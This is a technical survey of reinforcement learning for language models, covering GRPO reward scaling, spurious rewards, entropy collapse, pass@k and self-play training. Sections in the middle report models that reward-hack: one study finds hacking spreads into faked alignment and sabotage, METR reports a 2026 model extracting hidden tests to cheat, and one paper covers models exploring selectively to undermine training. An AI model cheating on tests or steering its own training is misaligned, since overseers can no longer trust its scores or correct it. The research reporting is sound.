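Format bonuses reward things like putting the final answer in a box so that a program can find it. A designer might keep the bonus tiny so that it doesn't compete with correctness, but GRPO's rescaling can undo that. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, and two of them earn 0.01 for the right format. After rescaling, those two have an advantage of 1.73, the same as if they had been the only correct answers.

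The rescaling can also cancel a bonus. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges an extra point for a correct verdict if the judge was also usually right when the two stories were swapped. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group and left incorrect verdicts at zero. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the doubling, so the bonus had practically no effect on training.

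*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a format reward with a reward for correctness by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and changing only the reward between runs. The model started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding any answer in a box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

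### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

The format reward was one of several that Shao and colleagues tried. The table shows the gains for the same model.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

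Other Qwen2.5 models also improved under most of these rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was informative. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than the models, correct rewards worked clearly better even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time with code and 28.0 per cent without. Training with the random reward raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence announcing that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain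 from the format reward disappeared.

This explains why more code would help but not why random rewards produce more code. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so random rewards push each response up as often as down. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 50 to 60 per cent before clipping stops it, but only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

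Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Several of their training runs improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Shao and colleagues had found no such gain in their main runs without clipping, but they also reported that results without it varied widely with the random seed. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. This comparison of sizes is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the rest of the signal averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small bias can build up over many steps.

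Wu and colleagues offer a different explanation, contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. When given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems published later, both scored zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

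The arithmetic test shows that random rewards don't teach a skill, but it doesn't prove that memory caused the original gains, because long calculations differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. They report, however, that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memory either.

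Chen and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit from random rewards because these rewards harm them less. In a group of $G$ answers with $n_c$ correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have provided exactly this amount of signal, so the expected signal left over is zero in both cases. The formula therefore doesn't explain why strong models improve, though it can explain why they fluctuate less.

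The effect of a reward also seems to depend on how far the model's earlier training has gone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to versions of a model saved at different stages. The earliest versions barely improved with either, later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy, but only at a more advanced stage. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the cause of the gains is still an open question. A designer therefore can't conclude from a rising score on an old benchmark that the reward was any good.

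### When a learned hack spreads

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an example. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pretend to share its developers' aims, cooperate with people who had harmful goals, and sabotage work when it acted as a coding assistant.

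Further training on ordinary chat requests made the model behave well in chat, but the bad behaviour continued in longer tasks where it acted on its own. Describing the hack as acceptable in the training prompts worked better. The model still learned the hack but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The hack earned the same reward with or without this permission, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. Cheating without permission fits a general pattern of acting against the developer's wishes, but permission makes it a way of following instructions.

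The study shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training environments, but not how often it happens, because the researchers taught the model about the hacks beforehand.

### Cheating in a 2026 model

Reward hacking now also makes it hard to measure what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

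| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures the ability to cheat as well as to do the work. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

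METR's post doesn't trace the cheating to a particular training reward, and notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But a reward for passing tests would favour this kind of cheating.

OpenAI refrained from penalising the model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. METR considers this good practice because it reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. A model could avoid such a penalty either by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down, and it would receive the same reward in both cases.

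## Exploration in language models trained on feedback

Training can reinforce only the responses that a language model writes, whatever the reward. Epsilon-greedy exploration would produce few useful responses, because a response may contain thousands of tokens and most alternatives to a sensible next token are nonsense. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Developers instead have the model write several responses to each prompt by sampling from its own probabilities, and training makes the better ones more likely.

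### Learning from a group of responses

The softmax temperature controls how varied the responses are. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits are 3 apart. The less likely one has a probability of 4.7 per cent at a temperature of 1, 0.7 per cent at 0.6 and 12 per cent at 1.5. Higher temperatures also lead to more mistakes.

When the $G$ responses to a prompt earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives every token in response $i$ the group-relative advantage

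$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single success among eight responses has an advantage of 2.65, and each failure has one of −0.38.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability 0.01. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 0.077.$$

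When a model's probability of solving a problem is 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight responses contain no success and provide no learning signal. The model needs about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 responses, to produce one group with a success. At a probability of 0.0001, it needs about 1,250 groups. Very easy problems waste samples too, since a model that is right 99 per cent of the time gets all eight answers right in 92 per cent of groups.

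Because training depends on the model's own samples, a model can also weaken the developer's training by exploring selectively. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning can make models do this in later training.

### How a policy loses its randomness

Suppose a problem has two correct methods. The model uses method A in 30 per cent of its responses and method B in 3 per cent, and the other 67 per cent are wrong. For simplicity, treat these as three actions. The average reward is 0.33, so both methods have an advantage of 0.67 before any rescaling. A basic policy gradient changes the logit of each action $a$ by

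$$\Delta z(a) = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a),$$

so A's logit rises ten times as much as B's, because the model uses A ten times as often. After one step with $\eta = 1$, A has a probability of 39 per cent and B of 3.3.

Later in training, method A might have a probability of 90 per cent, method B 4 per cent and wrong answers 6 per cent. Method B still has a positive advantage, but the next step lowers its probability to 3.8 per cent because A's logit rises faster and the probabilities must sum to one. The model becomes more reliable but less varied. As B gets rarer, fewer groups contain it, so it has less chance to recover. Researchers call a rapid early loss of randomness "entropy collapse".

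Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived how one training step changes the entropy of a softmax policy stored in a table:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\log\pi(a|s),\;\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\bigr).$$

The covariance is positive when the actions the model already favours tend to have higher advantages, and entropy then falls. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. A step lowers entropy by about $0.036\,\eta$ if the more likely token is better by 1, and raises it by the same amount if the less likely token is better by 1.

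In a test with Qwen2.5-7B that treated each whole response as one action, the covariance followed nearly the same curve as the drop in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's most likely responses are usually correct. Entropy collapse is therefore partly a side effect of a good starting model. If the model's most likely responses were no better than its rare ones, training would tend to concentrate less on the likely ones.

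### Entropy and the score

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families on mathematics and programming. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet on feedback. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and training used neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 steps, an average of 73 per cent of the drop in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in score came in the first 200 steps.

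One formula fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and the score $R$ on validation problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With made-up values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, the score is 33 per cent at an entropy of 1, 44 per cent at 0.5 and 49 per cent at 0.1. When the entropy runs out, the score stops at $b - a$, or 50 per cent. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

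The fit is good enough for a developer to use as an early warning that a run is about to stall, but it doesn't show that lost entropy causes the stall. Entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off, as they would if the model were running out of problems it could learn to solve. Cui and colleagues note that studies with other models, or with training data from outside the current policy, found different patterns. When Cui's team deliberately raised entropy, scores improved, but they found no relation between the level of entropy and the score.

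Low entropy may also harm calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were less well calibrated.

### Giving rare tokens more room

The clipping in PPO and GRPO leaves rare tokens much less room to rise than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore uses separate lower and upper limits in the objective

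$$\min\bigl(\rho\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A\bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The lower limit stays at 0.2, because widening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. The upper limit rises to 0.28. A token that reached the upper limit in every round would need 16 rounds instead of 22 to go from a probability of 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

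This change, called clip-higher, kept entropy up during training. It also raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 36 to 38 per cent, a gain of less than one problem. The complete method scored 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary GRPO. The method's components were added one after another, so each one's share of the gain might depend on the order.

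Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, from 42 to 50 per cent. It discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In a separate comparison, training with dynamic sampling reached the same score sooner than training without it, so some of the eight points may reflect faster learning rather than a higher final level.

Dynamic sampling saves computation on updates but doesn't help the model solve its hardest problems. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, a fixed-size group of samples rarely includes a correct answer to these problems, so dynamic sampling mostly discards them and trains on problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples per prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts, which makes better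 use of rare successes, though the model still has to find them.

### Entropy bonuses over a large vocabulary

An entropy bonus works well in many games but is harder to tune for language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better scores than the other methods they tried. The best coefficients in the games with hidden information were much larger, between 0.05 and 0.2.

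The size of the vocabulary offers one explanation, although their experiments didn't test it. Suppose one token is correct, 100,000 others are useless, and the correct one is worth 1 more than any of them. The policy that maximises expected value plus $c$ times entropy gives the useless tokens a total probability of

$$\frac{100{,}000\,e^{-1/c}}{1+100{,}000\,e^{-1/c}}.$$

At $c = 0.1$, the 100,000 useless tokens have a total probability of 82 per cent, whereas two useless moves in a game would have a total probability of 0.01 per cent. At $c = 0.05$, the total for the tokens falls to 0.02 per cent, but a response of 1,000 tokens would still have a 19 per cent chance of containing at least one useless token. The value of a single token in a long response is also often much less than 1, which lowers the safe coefficient further.

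*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds entropy to the advantage instead of to the objective. Words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, so the method strengthens the updates on those tokens. It treats the entropy as a fixed number when computing the gradient, so the model isn't directly rewarded for making the next token more random. A cap keeps the extra term from reversing the original update.

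Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. They score each token $y_i$ in a batch by

$$\bigl(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\bigr)\,\bigl(A(y_i)-\bar A\bigr),$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

Most tokens with such high scores are probably rare tokens in wrong responses. If the average log-probability is −0.5 and the average advantage is zero, even a near-certain token with the largest advantage possible in a group of eight scores only 1.3. A token with a probability of 0.2 per cent and an advantage of −1 scores 5.7. Training would make that token rarer still, even if the mistake was elsewhere in the response.

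Clip-Cov leaves a small random sample of high-scoring tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in but penalises changes to their probabilities. Both affect at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models on seven mathematics benchmarks. The averages are simple means of the seven scores and differ slightly from those Cui and colleagues report.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2025 |
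|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 16.2 |
| With clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 22.3 |
| With Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 22.7 |
| With KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 30.8 |

The larger model gained more. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because it had more unused ability from earlier training, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Clip-higher helped at first but then became unstable.

### KL penalties and resets

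A KL penalty towards the base model should also preserve variety, but the evidence for this is weak. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the penalty stabilised entropy but lowered the score. *DAPO* omits the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from the base model.

In prolonged training, a developer can keep the penalty but periodically make the current model the new reference, which resembles the stages of R-NaD. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, this factor is 7.4, so a model that starts with 1 per cent of its responses correct can reach only 7 per cent. If the developer resets the reference each time the model reaches its limit, the next two stages raise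 this to 36 and then 80 per cent.

With a coefficient as small as 0.001, this limit hardly matters, but the penalty can still build up over a long response. If the model drifts from the reference by 0.1 per token on average, the penalty for a response of 2,000 tokens is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. A reset removes that penalty but can't restore lost variety, because the new reference is as narrow as the current model. If the reset came after entropy had collapsed, the penalty would pull the model back towards its narrow policy whenever it started to explore again.

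### Rewarding one success in $k$ attempts

If a program can check the answers, a user may need only one correct response among many. The usual measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

If the designer trains directly on pass@$k$, the derivative is the weight given to an improvement in $p$ on each problem. With $k = 8$, the weight is 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.5$, so an improvement on the harder problem counts about 120 times as much. Ordinary training on correctness, which is pass@1, gives improvements in $p$ the same weight on every problem.

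Rewarding all eight responses whenever any of them succeeds would give them equal rewards, so their group-relative advantages would be zero. One solution is to reward a correct response only if the other seven fail. If two or more succeed, none is rewarded, which removes the incentive to concentrate on one method once the model solves a problem reliably.

Training for pass@$k$ gives up some reliability. When a single attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, pass@8 is already 99.6 per cent, so the objective offers little reward for further improvement, although a user who asks once still gets a wrong answer half the time. The model also can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Yu (2025) that pass@$k$ is more useful for diagnosing poor exploration than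 as a training objective.

### New solutions or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@$k$ to test whether training on verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

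Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. After training, it solves seven of the problems with probability 0.8 per attempt and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises to 56 per cent, but pass@256 falls to 70 per cent.

Lucky guesses can't explain most of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

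They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@$k$ improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Entropy collapse therefore accounts for only part of the loss. Raising the temperature spreads probability over many tokens, but it doesn't necessarily restore the particular solutions that training made rare. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised pass@$k$ at every $k$ tested.

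One reply is that these models had not trained or explored enough. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@$k$ slightly, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. They kept the reference model fixed, so this result is only weak evidence about penalties whose reference model is reset during training.

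More passes over the same problems can reduce the number that a model solves when given many attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the MATH training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. By the end, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight made up 64 per cent of the training weight, up from 16 per cent. Prolonged training therefore needs a supply of problems that the model can't yet solve reliably.

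Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success probability is 1/8, and its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100 per cent. Further training on the problem can hardly raise that figure, but may make solutions to other problems rarer. This argument is too strong for hard problems, where one success may be luck. If the true probability is 0.01, pass@256 is 92 per cent, but if it is 0.001, pass@256 is only 23 per cent, and training could still raise it a lot.

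Their experiments provide better evidence. After ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these changes could be luck, since a model with a 0.3 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 46 per cent of the time. But when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is less likely to be luck.

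The method can train on failures alone because it gives wrong answers a reward of −1 and can update the model even when every answer in a group is wrong. Each such update makes the sampled mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. A group with no correct answers produces no update only if the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. The study's main weakness is its choice of model. Wu and colleagues had found that this model could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, so it might have recalled the answers to some of the newly solved problems.

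The dispute is partly about what counts as a new solution. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), so most tests of that size would record the problem as unsolvable. Training that raises the success rate to one half only makes an existing response more likely, but it lets the user get an answer that the base model would almost never have produced.

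Improving a model's accuracy on each step can greatly raise its success rate on long solutions. If a solution has ten independent steps and the model gets each right 70 per cent of the time, it completes the whole solution in 2.8 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this effect to argue that practice on solvable problems can sharpen a model's existing skills enough for it to find longer solutions it could not reach before.

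Other work from 2026 gives more support to the narrower view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which outputs models produced but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. That result concerns one kind of representation, and a model could combine unchanged skills in new ways. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found entropy collapse even in models that set their own problems.

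The method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies problems that the base model solves only occasionally and protects them, so that the model does not lose the ability to solve them during training. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary training came from keeping these problems solvable, which an average pass@1 score does not show. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them will gain most from extra attempts on these problems, since a hundred more attempts add almost nothing when the model is nearly always right on the first.

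## Language models trained against opponents

An opponent that improves along with a language model can keep the model's training from becoming too easy. The opponent is often a copy of the model, so the difficulties of self-play also occur in this much larger system.

### Games with a winner

Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues introduced SPIRAL in 2025. It trains one language model to play both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards), and a negotiation in which each player values the resources differently and doesn't know the other's values. The model reads the rules and the position, reasons in text and gives its move. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A program determines the result, so there is no learned judge for the model to mislead.

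*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 generated games to the three from SPIRAL. GPT-5 writes the rules and code of each new game inside a template that fixes how rewards and hidden information work. A model from a different family then writes its own version from the same rules, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. The resulting 29 families of games include 336 variants, which differ in their rules, their size or the way the text displays the position.

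### A separate baseline for each seat

Policy gradient methods compare each result with a baseline, usually an average of other results. In zero-sum self-play, the two seats' rewards sum to 0 in every game, so their joint average is always 0, but each seat's average can be far from 0 because most games favour the player who moves first.

Suppose the first player wins 70 per cent of games and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. With a shared baseline of 0, a win has an advantage of 1 for either player. With separate baselines, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, whose wins are rarer.

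The choice of baseline affects the noise in the update but not its average. With a baseline of 0, a small batch mostly reinforces whatever the first player happened to do. Separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage from 1 to 0.84 in this example, and to 0.19 if the first player wins 95 per cent of the time.

SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat. This works for three games that the model plays constantly, but GameSmith has hundreds of variants, and each comes up only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore use a baseline called CRAB, which combines two estimates:

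$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\,m}{K+\kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average result of $K$ other plays of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The prediction $m$ comes from a simple model of how rules, size and seat affect results across all the games. In the main runs, $K$ was at least 4 and $\kappa$ was 4. With $K = 4$, an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. In a test with a frozen model, the mean squared error was 0.096 for the combined baseline, 0.129 for the prediction alone and 0.240 for the batch average alone.

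CRAB also subtracts $0.5\,V(s)$ from each advantage, where $V(s)$ is a rule-based estimate of how good the position is. Potential-based shaping with a potential of $0.5\,V$ would have the same effect, so the extra term doesn't change which policies are best.

### What the models learned

Before any reinforcement learning, each model learned to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

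| Model | Untrained | SPIRAL games: imitation, then self-play | GameSmith games: imitation | Self-play, running averages | Self-play, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6, then 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4, then 68.8 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7, then 42.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7, then 63.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

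Most of the improvement came from imitation, which accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained with the GameSmith games and CRAB. Imitating the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised that model to 60.8, so much of the benefit probably came from the teacher's reasoning rather than the games. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, well below the untrained model's.

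Self-play with CRAB added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. With running averages as the baseline on the same games, the change ranged from −0.6 to 1.7, so the choice of baseline mattered about as much as self-play. Each self-play figure comes from a selected checkpoint of one training run, while the imitation figures come from the end of training. The smallest gains may be due to chance or checkpoint selection.

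Li and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B-Base models on 54 game variants that were new to them. The models played best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a fixed opponent of the same size. Self-play on the SPIRAL games raised the share of series won from 26.7 to 33.5 per cent, and self-play on the GameSmith games with CRAB raised it from 39.7 to 42.5 per cent. Neither model reached parity with the opponent, and most of the GameSmith model's lead over the SPIRAL model was there before self-play began. Some of the difference arose because the SPIRAL model broke the rules, losing a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied cell or exceeding the length limit.

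These win rates don't show how exploitable the models are. Good play in Kuhn poker requires randomness, and Li and colleagues trained without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, the terms that stop smaller agents from cycling. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, which would show whether language models have the same problem.

When the models trained on the three SPIRAL games, draws rose from between 7 and 13 per cent of games in the first 20 training steps to between 25 and 31 per cent in the last 20. Two good players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so more draws can be a sign of skill, but a model learns nothing from a game that always ends the same way. With CRAB and the larger set of games, draws made up 5 to 14 per cent of games at the end of training.

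### Setting problems of the right difficulty

Most reasoning tasks have no second player, but one model can act as both a proposer, which writes a problem, and a solver, which tries to answer it. The solver receives a reward for correct answers, and the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

The simplest reward for the proposer is $1-s$, which makes one side's gain the other's loss. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train models that answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, searches for related facts and writes a question that should lead to that answer. With this reward alone, the proposer could earn the maximum reward by asking unanswerable questions.

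To prevent this, the solver first has to answer the question using the documents the proposer found, mixed with four unrelated ones. The unrelated documents guard against questions that only make sense for the proposer's documents. For example, after reading five biographies, the proposer could ask who was born first. The solver could answer this if given only those five biographies, but not when searching the whole collection.

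Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with impossible problems through the reward. The proposer gets 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and $1-s$ otherwise. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted this to programming. One role introduces a bug into real software and weakens the tests that would reveal it, and the other repairs the code. The first role's reward is

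$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1-(1+\alpha)\,s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. The formula appears to favour the hardest problem that is still solvable. But the proposer is paid on a small sample of attempts, and at a very hard problem these usually all fail. For a valid problem that the solver solves with probability $p$, the expected reward over $n$ attempts is

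$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)\bigl[\,p+(1-p)^n\,\bigr].$$

With $n = 8$, the expected reward is −0.28 at $p = 0.05$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.5$. It peaks at 0.37 when $p$ is about 0.26, while Wei and colleagues give the best target as around 0.2. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives Absolute Zero's reward, which peaks at the same $p$. More attempts move the peak towards harder problems, to about $p = 0.06$ with 64 attempts.

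Problems of intermediate difficulty also suit the solver. At $p = 0.26$, about 91 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, and so provide a learning signal. Rewards within a group vary most at $p = 0.5$, so some designers aim for that instead. Chae and colleagues did this by changing Absolute Zero's reward to $1-2|s-0.5|$, still with 0 when all attempts failed or all succeeded. Final accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

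The exact form of the reward may matter less than these calculations suggest. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, training worked almost as well. They suggest that the proposer can learn little about what made a bug hard from a single noisy solve rate. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. When instructed only to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. The solver learned more when the instructions were to delete large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

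### Training both roles

Training both roles also worked better than training either one alone. In Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with an average of 41.5 on seven question-answering tests. Training only the solver raised this to 44.2, training only the proposer to 41.7, and training both to 49.5. Against a fixed proposer, the solver's training reward quickly rose to nearly 0.9, while its scores on two of the tests rose and then fell. The solver had overfitted to one opponent, as game-playing agents do. When both roles trained, the solver's reward rose and then dipped slightly as the questions became harder, while its test scores kept improving.

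Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. Training on stored bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than training both roles together, and training only the bug-writing role made the model worse at repairs. The full method raised scores by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It scored consistently higher than a model trained in the same software environments with human-written problem descriptions and tests.

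### A penalty that stopped the questions

In the main version of Search Self-play, the proposer gets a reward of 0 for an invalid question. When Lu and colleagues tried a small penalty of −0.1 instead, the proposer's choices became steadily more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero.

The proposer learned with REINFORCE, one question at a time and without a baseline. When an invalid question earns 0, it doesn't change the model, and only valid questions become more likely. When it earns −0.1, it becomes less likely and its probability spreads to other text, most of which is also invalid. If 5 per cent of questions are valid and earn 0.5 on average, valid questions contribute 0.025 to the average reward per question and invalid ones contribute −0.095. Most of the update then makes invalid questions less likely, with little information about which questions would be valid.

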